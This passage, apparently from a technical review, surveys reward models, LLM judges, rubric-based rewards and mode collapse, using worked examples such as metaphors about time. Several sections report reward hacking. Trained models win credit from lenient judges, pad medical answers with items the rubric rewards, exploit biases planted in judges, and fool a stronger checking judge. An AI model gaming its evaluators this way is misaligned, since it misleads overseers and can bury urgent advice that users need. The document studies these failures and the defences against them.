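These systems date from 2025, and overall scores have since risen slightly. *Skill-RM* (2026), in which an LLM judge follows a written evaluation procedure and can call on tools, reports an average of 85.0, or 86.0 when the judge also gets material specific to each request. Progress on ties is harder to track. *VERA* (October 2026) still lists the two LMUnit results as published reference scores, but warns that they can't be compared with the Ties results of its own judges, which pick a winner and give no margins. *Beyond Rubrics*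 (2026) drops the Ties prompts because they don't fit its set-up.

The decimals in such tables are themselves a small case of false precision. With 102 prompts, the difference between 90.1 and 90.6 is worth half a prompt. By a rough calculation, the sampling error on the overall average is about two points either way, so the table can't settle whether a system with 85.0 is really better than one with 84.1. (Both systems face the same prompts, which makes a direct comparison somewhat tighter than this.)

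Training data can strongly affect how evenly a reward model treats equal answers. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, on two collections of preference data. The Ties score was 62.4 with one collection, 56.0 with the other and 87.6 with both. Combining the collections does not reliably produce such a large gain, since it raised the score of a Tülu-based reward model only from 57.5 to 60.6.

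It isn't clear how much a high Ties score helps in practice. The researchers also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and chat. The results correlated strongly with average RewardBench 2 scores (0.87) but less strongly with Ties scores. The researchers attribute the weaker correlation to the tests, which don't require the skill that Ties measures. The tests all grade one answer at a time, so they couldn't have shown whether a reward model that gives right answers similar scores keeps a language model's answers varied.

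### What 25 raters reveal

For open-ended requests, the nearest equivalent to the Ties test is to ask many people about the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this with Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot. GPT-4o classified 58 per cent of the queries as involving creative content. The researchers also used prompts from Infinity-Chat to measure how repetitive models are.

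The 31,250 human annotations cover only 50 prompts. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from one to five, giving 18,750 ratings, and 25 people judged each of ten pairs of answers, giving the other 12,500. Preference datasets usually have far fewer labels per item. HelpSteer3, which Jiang and colleagues mention, has three. If a population is evenly split between two answers, three raters drawn from it at random will all agree a quarter of the time.

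A vote of 25 raters gives only a rough estimate of how many people prefer an answer. If 15 of them prefer answer A, the best estimate of A's support is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 41 to 79 per cent. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is a gap of between −0.37 and 1.34, which is compatible with either a clear win for A or a slight lead for B. If the share stayed at 60 per cent, it would take 93 raters to rule out an even split. Even then, the vote would not show whether the 40 per cent who chose B were indifferent between the answers or appalled by A.

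The raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Jiang and colleagues measured this disagreement with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same verdict and highest when the verdicts are spread evenly over all the options. They compared the average human ratings with the scores of six leading reward models and four LLM judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers. All three kinds of score tracked human ratings less well on answers that were similar in quality or that divided the raters.

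Some of that drop would occur even with perfect reward models. Correlations shrink when the items are nearly alike, just as height predicts weight poorly among people of about the same height. The human average is also less reliable where raters disagree. If ratings vary by about one point from person to person, an average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2, so a second panel could easily reverse the order of two answers that differ by 0.1. A fair benchmark would be how well one panel's ratings predict another's on the same answers. The finding still matters for training, where reward models are mainly used to choose among answers that are already fairly good.

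One of the study's measures has the same problem as the two groups of loan raters. For pairs, it defines disagreement as one minus the share of raters on the more popular side, with each tie counting as half a vote for that side. A pair therefore scores 0.5 when the raters split evenly, but also when all 25 agree that it is a tie. The raw annotations distinguish the two cases, and the researchers got similar results when they selected the contested answers in other ways.

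### Why raters disagree

Reward-model training usually treats disagreement among annotators as error. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: underspecified requests, differences of style, refusals to answer, and annotator mistakes. Most disagreements came from causes such as underspecified requests and taste in style. Standard reward models failed to distinguish pairs with a unanimous verdict from pairs decided by a split vote.

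An underspecified request often divides raters because each fills in the missing facts differently. One imagines a reliable brother between jobs, and another imagines a gambler. They might give the same advice if they imagined the same man. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the training data. It includes assumptions like these, the rater's values and the instructions the rater received.

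Ordinary preference learning with hidden context provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often an answer beats the alternatives on average. For example, half the raters might give a divisive reply 9 and the other half give it 1, while everyone gives a bland reply 5. Each is compared with two other replies, one that everyone gives 7 and one that everyone gives 3. The divisive reply wins half of its comparisons against each. The bland reply always loses to the 7 and always beats the 3. Both win 50 per cent of their comparisons on average, so an ordinary reward model would rank them equally.

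The pattern of wins differs, though, and the paper's method learns from it. Instead of one score per answer, the reward model produces a distribution of scores, which would be wide for the divisive reply and narrow for the bland one. The researchers tried this on data from Anthropic in which some raters judged replies on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Their models detected the mixture without labels. When the researchers ranked replies by the low end of each distribution, the reward models were less likely to favour harmful replies when prompts were designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

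Developers can tell from a wide distribution of scores that an answer is divisive, but not which users would dislike it. Ranking answers cautiously, by the low end of the distribution, favours bland replies over ones that some people love. This may be sensible for dangerous requests, but it works poorly for choosing metaphors.

Another approach is to check whether a reward model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often things happen. Among pairs where the model gives A a 60 per cent chance, raters should choose A 60 per cent of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, extend the idea from single outcomes to whole rankings, partly so that developers can tell consensus from contested cases. They found that reward models' calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy on a benchmark, so a model can be good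 at predicting which response raters prefer and still be wrong about how evenly they are split.

They also show how pooling can hide errors. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain in two different seasons, and it rains on 20 per cent of such days in one season and 40 per cent in the other. The forecasts look calibrated overall but are wrong in both seasons. A reward model could likewise match its raters on average while misjudging each group of them. Even a perfectly calibrated model couldn't distinguish indifferent raters from raters evenly split between opposed camps, because 50 per cent is the right probability for both. Thies and colleagues point to a method that may do better, in which Halpern and colleagues train a set of reward models so that their combined verdicts match how annotators divide. Half of the set could then favour lending and half refusing, while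 all of them could give nearly equal scores to two responses when annotators don't mind which is chosen.

### Checking a judge against people

Developers normally check an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. This works badly when a rater could reasonably give several ratings but the form accepts only one, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) calls "rating indeterminacy".

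Two people rating whether a reply about the loan is "supportive" might both think that yes and no are equally reasonable, but one ticks yes and the other ticks no. The data then records a disagreement, although they hold the same view. An LLM judge that always answers yes will lose marks against the second rater, who also considers yes reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to tick every rating they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judges that scored best on the usual forced-choice check performed up to 31 per cent worse than the ones their method selected.

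Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by dropping the difficult items. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tests judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with several human verdicts on each pair of answers, but counts only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs (62 per cent) on which the humans were unanimous. This is a reasonable way to get a clean accuracy figure, but it doesn't measure accuracy on the other 38 per cent.

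How finely a judge appears to discriminate also depends on how a developer asks. When Malik and colleagues had LLM judges rate each answer separately from one to ten, the judges often gave several answers the same rating. When the judges saw four answers together, they had to pick one as the best. A forced choice can therefore be finer than the same judge's separate ratings would support. Malik and colleagues describe the coarse ratings as a lack of granularity, which is a fair criticism when one answer is correct and three are wrong. For four good metaphors, equal ratings might be the most accurate result.

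Some of this lost information can be recovered. The judge in the MT-Bench experiments assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, and the researchers use all nine probabilities. A judge that puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8 has the same average score as one that is certain of 7. Keeping the whole distribution preserves that difference, though a judge's uncertainty may not match the spread of human opinion.

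Creative writing is especially hard to score. Jain and colleagues found that people often disagree even about whether two pieces are meaningfully different. Jiang and colleagues tested four judges on open-ended prompts and found their quality ratings least dependable where people's tastes diverged. Repeating the judgement doesn't solve this, because an LLM judge at temperature zero could give the river metaphor an 8 every time whether or not readers agree. Changing the order of the answers is a better test, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. *VERA* averages its results over four different orders for each set of answers.

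### When averages are informative

Developers can reply that false precision in individual scores matters little, because they usually average over many prompts and random errors cancel out. For some claims that is right. If raters prefer one model's answers to another's on 550 of 1,000 prompts, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 52 to 58 per cent. The first model is more popular with those raters on that kind of prompt, even if many of the individual verdicts could easily have gone the other way.

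The average doesn't show which answer was better on a particular prompt, whether users in general share the raters' tastes, or how strongly the outvoted raters preferred the other answer. A 50 per cent win rate can mean that nobody can tell two models apart, or that half of the users strongly prefer one and half the other. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* similarly suggests that accuracy on individual pairs may be the better guide when a reward model will be used in training, where it ranks single responses, and that rank correlation may be the better guide when it will be used to compare whole language models.

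Good averages on a benchmark don't guarantee good training either. Malik and colleagues trained language models with nine reward models that scored between about 50 and 69 on RewardBench 2. All nine came from the same family as the language model and had learned from similar prompts. The trained language models averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on other tests. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, but gaps of almost 20 points among the decent ones barely affected the result.

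The argument that errors cancel is weakest for the reward model. A rater who is indifferent between a river metaphor and a landlord metaphor may choose the river today and the landlord tomorrow, and over many raters those choices balance out. But a trained reward model is a fixed function. If chance variation in its training data leads it to score river metaphors 0.05 higher than landlord ones, a gap of about that size will recur whenever the two compete, and each update will push the language model towards the river.

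## Turning open-ended tasks into checkable ones

A reward model reduces all of an answer's qualities to one score, and accidents of training can decide which of two good answers scores higher. Developers can instead check each part of quality separately. They write a list of criteria for a particular request, called a rubric, then ask an LLM judge which criteria an answer meets and turn the verdicts into a reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, traces the idea to education. DeepSeek trained its V4 model partly with a reward model guided by rubrics.

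If this works, writing a metaphor becomes a task much like counting divisors, with several small checks in place of one. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A good answer to an open-ended request meets criteria that someone can write down.
2. A judge can check each criterion reliably.
3. A weighted sum of the checks ranks answers as good judges would.
4. The ranking stays accurate when a model trains to score well on it.

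The fourth premise can fail even if the other three hold for every answer the model gave before training, because training changes the answers.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer. A language model reads each question and its reference answer, then writes a rubric, usually with seven or eight items. It labels each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a mistake to avoid). For example, one question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. An answer must apply the right formula and recommend about 150 milliequivalents, and it should explain why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

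The model in training then writes 16 answers to the question, and a judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks them in one of two ways. In the explicit version, it decides whether each criterion is met, and the reward is a weighted share:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

Essential items have a weight of 1.0, Important ones 0.7 and Optional ones 0.3. Pitfall items have a weight of 0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding the mistake. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from one to ten. Either this rating or the weighted score can serve as the reward in GRPO. A rubric with one item, "the final answer is nine", gives the same reward as RLVR on the divisor count, so Gunjal and colleagues describe RLVR as a special case of their method.

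The implicit version did best. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written grading criteria, it scored up to 31 per cent higher in relative terms than training with a judge that rated answers without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7 per cent. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well. The HealthBench gain may be overstated because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test, so the model could have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The smaller gain on the multiple-choice test is harder to explain that way.

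Most of these questions also have a right answer at their core, so they are more like the divisor count than the metaphor. The reference answers matter a good deal. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer in view led to a score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one and 34.8 for human-written rubrics. A reference metaphor is just one of countless good answers, and a rubric based on it may require features that the others don't need.

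### Five criteria for a metaphor about time

Here is an invented rubric for "Write a metaphor about time", with the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Describes time as something else | Essential | 1.0 |
| Uses an image the reader can picture | Essential | 1.0 |
| Conveys a property of time, such as that it can't be reversed | Important | 0.7 |
| Avoids "time is money", "time flies" and rivers | Pitfall | 0.9 |
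| Fits into one sentence | Optional | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 3.9. A reasonable judge might mark five answers like this:

| Answer | Criterion missed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a landlord who raises the rent every year and never mends the roof. | None | 1.00 |
| Time is a slow thief who starts with the names. | None | 1.00 |
| Time is a conveyor belt that moves everything forward and never stops. | None | 1.00 |
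| Time is a river that never flows back. | Avoids rivers | 0.77 |
| Every year the stairs in my father's house grow steeper. | Describes time as something else | 0.74 |

The landlord and the thief tie even though they are quite different, which is an advantage over a reward model that would almost certainly score one higher. But the dull conveyor belt also gets full marks. The stairs, which many readers would like best, come last, below even the river, because the sentence never mentions time.

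Suppose the landlord, the thief and the conveyor belt get full marks in a GRPO group and the stairs fails. The first three answers each get an advantage of 0.58 and the stairs gets −1.73, so the update makes the model more likely to write the first three and less likely to write the stairs. When every answer in a group gets full marks, all the advantages are zero, so a model that reliably writes conveyor belts gets no further training signal from this request.

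A developer could add "the image is surprising" to the rubric. The judge would then have to decide what counts as surprising, which is about as hard as deciding which metaphor is good.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Medical rubrics also have gaps that models can learn to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. To check for reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the answers, they had a panel of three leading models compare the model's answers from before and after training.

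The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged the same answers without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The content of the rubrics may explain the decline. The researchers sorted 12,956 criteria by what they require and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight went to containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent to being correct or leaving something out. Someone who knows the subject can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way in which an answer might be bloated, overconfident or subtly false. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of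 other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and doesn't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

Asking for more Pitfall items may not help. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2. They suggest that models write weak Pitfalls because foreseeing likely mistakes takes experience. The metaphor rubric has the same weakness, since its Pitfall item rules out only three of the hundreds of clichés that exist.

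### Judges that give credit too easily

Whether the second premise holds depends heavily on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the panel, criterion by criterion. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts matched the panel's about 92 per cent of the time in both fields. Those of GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, matched 82.9 per cent of the time in medicine and 75.8 per cent in science. In science, 19.8 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts wrongly gave credit and only 4.4 per cent wrongly withheld it.

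Training rewards the model for finding answers that a lenient judge wrongly credits, so the judge's errors do more than add random noise. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and counted how many of these credits the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end, most of what the model appeared to be learning was how to get credit it hadn't earned. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

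The cases where a judge wrongly gave credit fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only some parts of a criterion. In the second, it only implied the required point. In the third, it was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The criterion "Conveys a property of time" is prone to all these errors because a generous judge could find such a property in almost any object. For example, the judge could give credit for a spoon because it empties a bowl gradually.

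The panel also consists of language models, though its members agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with each other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from about 56 to 85 per cent, where guessing would give 50. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed also changes the trained model.

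### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

In a weighted sum, several small successes can offset one failure. This is harmless if the failure is minor. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows what happens when the failure is serious.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with the usual weighted sum, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1. This is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind the model trained on. Appropriateness, however, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states that someone needs emergency care. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which was that the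 advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in text.

When the reward is a sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to it as a correct decision about whether to call an ambulance, and is far easier to produce. The researchers saw this before any training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

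They then tried to repair the damage:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that count only if every item holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating from a judge that reads the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
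| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights or the length had almost no effect, while changing how the verdicts combine recovered about a third of the loss. Grouping works by changing which improvements raise the score most. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model meets two easy ones 90 per cent of the time each and a hard one, the decision about the ambulance, 20 per cent of the time. If the criteria are independent, the model meets all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2. A small improvement on the hard criterion is multiplied by 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), while the same improvement on an easy one is multiplied by only 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). In a plain sum with equal weights, both improvements would raise the score by the same amount.

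None of the repairs restored appropriateness to its original level. The untrained model had an advantage on this measure because its short, cautious answers avoided many of the physicians' complaints, even though they failed most of the detailed criteria. The scores also came from an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not clinicians.

On writing tasks, by contrast, appropriateness rose by 16 points with the same weighted sum, and two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. The paper doesn't settle why, but suggests that a model may integrate extra material into a story where it would simply append it to medical advice. The collapse in medicine therefore doesn't prove that a rubric for metaphors would fail in the same way. The medical remedy might not suit metaphors, either. If a metaphor had to meet all five criteria in the rubric to score at all, the stairs metaphor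 would drop from 0.74 to zero, while the conveyor belt metaphor would keep its full marks.

### How the ranking breaks down, and attempts to save it

Breakdown can happen early in training. In a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases (towards long or flattering answers, for example) and random noise. A model can raise its score by improving quality or by exploiting the biases. Reward hacking occurs when exploiting the biases raises the score while quality stalls or falls. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to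 478 training steps.

Using a better judge to catch the problem also has limits. The same review cites work in which judges that reason before scoring seemed to resist hacking, but the trained model's answers were also fooling the stronger judge that the researchers used as a check. That model won 89.6 per cent of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, which is alarming because an excellent writer might have won just as often.

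Researchers have proposed several defences:

- Some revise the rubric during training. As the model changes, a language model compares pairs of its answers and writes new criteria for the differences it finds. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step for problems like the ones they found.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model can't tune its answers to one fixed list.
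- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in rubrics and repairs them before training starts.
- *Judging the Judges* combines several judges, so that fooling one of them earns less.
- Mahmoud and colleagues look for the right moment to stop. They sample answers from the model with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. When this gap stopped shrinking, the panel's scores had usually peaked too.

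*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the KL penalty, the standard defence against over-optimisation, restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

Revising the rubric is the most promising of these for open-ended requests because it can address faults that nobody foresaw. A developer who noticed too many conveyor belts in the answers could add them to the list of clichés, but the model might then start overusing escalators. A rubric also scores one answer at a time, so it can't detect when a thousand users receive answers with the same landlord in them.

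### Checks drawn from reference answers

A second approach does without the judge during training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, call it reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards, or RLVRR. It works in five steps:

1. A language model writes up to three reference answers to each request.
2. It lists the key points of the references and picks out a few keywords for each point. The keywords make up about 15 per cent of the text.
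3. It also writes short programs that check style, such as length and formatting.
4. During training, a program finds the longest run of keywords that appear in the same order in the new answer and in a reference, allowing for gaps. It divides the length of this run by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. The average over the key points is the content score.
5. The reward is the average of the content score and the style score.

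Suppose the only reference is "Time is a river that carries us to the sea", with the keywords "river", "carries" and "sea". The answer "Time is a river, and the sea can wait" has two of the three keywords in the right order, so its content score is 0.67. An answer that compares time to a landlord scores zero. With three references, the program takes the best match for each key point, so the landlord answer would score well only if a reference also mentioned a landlord. Checking whether an answer resembles a few good answers is a reasonable way to test an explanation of photosynthesis, but a poor way to test a metaphor.

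Counting keywords can also lead to reward hacking, depending on the formula. When the researchers rewarded the model for the share of keywords in its answer, regardless of their order, it wrote very long answers to include more of them. Its average score across five chat and instruction-following benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

With the full formula, RLVRR did better on those benchmarks than the alternatives. A base model with three billion parameters scored 31.1 when trained with RLVRR, 28.8 with a reward model, and 28.3 with a rubric and a judge. Supervised fine-tuning on ten times as many examples came close, at 30.5.

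Jiang and colleagues also claim that their method unifies training on both kinds of task. They tested this by training the same base model on different mixtures of 10,000 requests:

| Training requests and rewards | Mathematics average | Open-ended average |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only, program check | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Open-ended only, RLVRR | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half mathematics with a program check, half open-ended with RLVRR | 51.9 | 30.7 |
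| Half mathematics with a program check, half open-ended with a reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |

Training on a mix of open-ended and checkable tasks barely reduced performance on either kind, at least for one small model. However, the open-ended benchmarks grade each answer separately, so they don't measure variety.

To measure variety, the researchers sampled five answers to each request and calculated Self-BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases the answers share. A lower score means more variety. RLVRR scored 24.0, the reward model 23.9 and the developers' own post-trained version of the model 23.7. These figures support the claim that RLVRR preserves as much variety as training with a reward model, but not the paper's stronger statement that it increases variety. Self-BLEU would also count five river metaphors as varied if they used different words, and measures of shared vocabulary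 matched human judgements of difference worst in the study by Jain and colleagues.

### Choosing between answers

A program can also check an open-ended task that has been rewritten as a multiple-choice question. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, start with preference pairs like those used for DPO. They shuffle each pair, show the two answers to the model as A and B, and ask which is better. The model reasons about the choice and gives a letter. A program returns one if the letter matches the preferred answer in the data and zero if it doesn't.

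The check is exact, but the answer key only records somebody's preference. If raters had split evenly between the landlord and the river, the answer in the key would be arbitrary, and the model would still get full reward for guessing it. This method therefore moves the judgement into the data without making it more certain.

This method also trains the model to judge answers in the hope that it will write better ones. Training on multiple-choice questions alone made the model's replies very short, so the researchers had to add some ordinary reward-model training at a tenth of the weight. In the paper's first version, the average gain on eight benchmarks was 5.99 points over the untrained model, but only 2.41 over the better of two models trained with a reward model. A later version, with seven benchmarks, gives gains over reward-model training of 3.29 points for a 14-billion-parameter model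 and 2.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons to train the writing directly. Its judge is a pairwise generative reward model, a language model that states principles of good writing for the request, uses them to criticise two answers, and scores both. The training software picks one answer at random from each group as the reference. Each of the others gets a reward of one if it beats the reference and minus one if it doesn't. Jia and colleagues report steadier improvement and less hacking than with a reward model that scores answers singly. The reward has only two values, like the one for the divisor count, but it still depends on a judge's opinion. When all the answers are good, about half still lose to a typical reference unless the judge can declare a tie.

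### Games that produce their own answer key

In self-play, a model improves by competing or cooperating with copies of itself. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) finds that researchers have used it mostly for checkable tasks such as mathematics and programming. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to writing by adapting the party game *Who Is the Spy?*.

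Five copies of a model receive the same writing prompt, but the software hides a fifth of the text from one of them, the spy. Each copy writes a story, reads the others' stories, and votes on who the spy was. Voters earn a reward for naming the right player, which a program can check because the software chose the spy. Writers lose reward when they attract votes, and those who saw the full prompt also gain when the votes go to the spy. Training alternates between writing and voting, so that the voters improve along with the writers.

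Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts. They placed the game-trained model above the untrained one on 80 per cent of the prompts from one collection and 85 per cent from another. Against a model trained on rubrics with GPT-4o as the judge, the game-trained model was about even, winning 48.9 and 48.2 per cent of comparisons, and it avoided about $900 in judging costs. It did slightly better on novelty and emotion and worse on coherence and consistency. GPT-4o also judged the comparison between these two models, which may have favoured the rubric-trained model because it had trained on GPT-4o's judgements.

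The game makes only half of the task checkable. A program can confirm who the spy was, but a writer's reward depends on how many players suspected that writer, and a comment in the paper's pseudocode describes that part as "non-verifiable". Wang and colleagues defend this reward by showing that GPT-4o also gave lower rankings to stories that drew more votes. The skills also didn't always transfer between tasks. A model that had played the game only with mathematics won 40.9 per cent of creative writing comparisons against the same model before training.

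The method needs a prompt with enough detail to hide. "Write a metaphor about time" has five words, so hiding a fifth of it removes one word. If that word is "time", the spy writes about something else and the others notice at once. Players could then avoid suspicion by mentioning time as plainly as possible, and the player who wrote about steep stairs would probably get the most votes.

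## Mode collapse: definition, measurement and extent

Scores for single answers don't measure variety, so researchers ask a model the same question many times and sort its answers into modes. A mode is a group of answers that count as the same for the purpose at hand, such as all the replies that name Peru. Mode collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on a few modes even though other acceptable ones exist.

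Not every loss of variety fits this definition. Suppose we ask a base model 16 times how many divisors 196 has. It gives the correct answer, 9, ten times and answers 8, 10 or 12 the other six times. After training, it always answers 9. Training has removed only wrong answers, and the question should get the same answer every time. A model that always names Spain when asked for a Spanish-speaking country is just as consistent, but it has collapsed because about twenty answers are correct.

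Mode collapse within a model is separate from similarity between models. If one company's model always compares time to a river and another's always compares it to a landlord, both have collapsed, but they use different metaphors. Two models that name all twenty countries in identical proportions have not collapsed, but a user gains no variety by switching between them.

Whether a model looks collapsed also depends on the baseline. The usual baselines are an even spread over every acceptable mode, the same model before training, and the answers of a group of people. People asked to name a Spanish-speaking country probably don't name twenty of them equally often, so a model can look collapsed compared with an even spread but normal compared with people.

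### When two answers count as the same

A figure for mode collapse means little without the rule used to sort answers into modes. For example, a model asked for a metaphor about time might answer "Time is a river that carries us to the sea" or "Time is a stream that never turns back". If only identical wording counts as the same mode, these are two modes, and hardly any model will look collapsed on this request. If all comparisons to moving water count as one mode, both answers belong to it. A stricter critic might put every metaphor about the passing of time into one mode, and then nearly every model would count as collapsed.

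Word-level measures count rewordings of the same answer as variety. Embedding measures do this less, but they give only the distance between two answers, without a threshold for counting them as different.

Word-level and embedding measures of variety can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories written by a base model and by a version post-trained to reason before answering. Variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their word-level measure but fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on their embedding measure. They conclude that the trained model tells similar stories in varied language. Part of the word-level rise may instead reflect less repetition within each story, which the measure also penalises. A base model that repeats its own phrases would score low even if its stories had nothing in common.

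For some tasks, a program can sort answers into modes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark made from five kinds of puzzle. Its program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which mode it belongs to. In one puzzle, the model must combine 3, 6 and 9 to make 18. The program assigns 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 + 3 + 9 to the same mode and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 to a different one. The other four kinds of puzzle involve colouring graphs, solving equations step by step, planning meals from a list of ingredients, and writing short functions that return a divisor of each number they receive.

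A program can apply a rule for telling answers apart without error, but people still have to choose the rule. In the divisor puzzle, ModeBench counts 2 and 9 as different answers for the number 18. When d'Aliberti and colleagues treated such a pair as one answer, because 2 × 9 = 18, some results changed a lot. On the second difficulty level, mode replay, a training method they propose for preserving several solutions, raised the average number of different solutions in eight attempts by 0.43 under the original rule but by 0.08 under the coarser one.

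Counting known clichés misses any that aren't on the list. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), models given a list of overused character names to avoid overused other names instead. The paper therefore measures repetition without a list, as the chance that two characters picked at random from all of a model's stories share a name.

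### The chance that two correct answers differ

ModeBench uses nearly the same idea. Its main measure, pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), is the probability that two correct answers to the same request belong to different modes.

Let q be one mode's share of the model's correct answers. The first answer falls in that mode with probability q, and so does the second, so both do with probability q². Adding these squares over all the modes gives the chance that the two answers match, and the rest is the chance that they differ:

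PCMD = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …)

If 50 per cent of a model's correct answers name Spain, 30 per cent Mexico and 20 per cent Peru, the squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so PCMD is 0.62. If the shares are 95, 4 and 1 per cent, the squares add up to about 0.90 and PCMD is about 0.10. An even spread over twenty countries would give 0.95, and a model that always gives the same answer would score zero.

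Dividing one by the chance of a match gives the effective number of modes, which is easier to picture. It is 2.6 for the first model and 1.1 for the second. Both models can name three countries, but the second names the same one almost every time.

Researchers estimate PCMD as the share of pairs of correct replies that differ. Eight correct replies form 28 pairs. If five name Spain, two name Mexico and one names Peru, 11 pairs match (ten for Spain and one for Mexico) and 17 differ, so the estimate is 17/28, or 0.61.

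More familiar measures can rise while this one falls. The commonest is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

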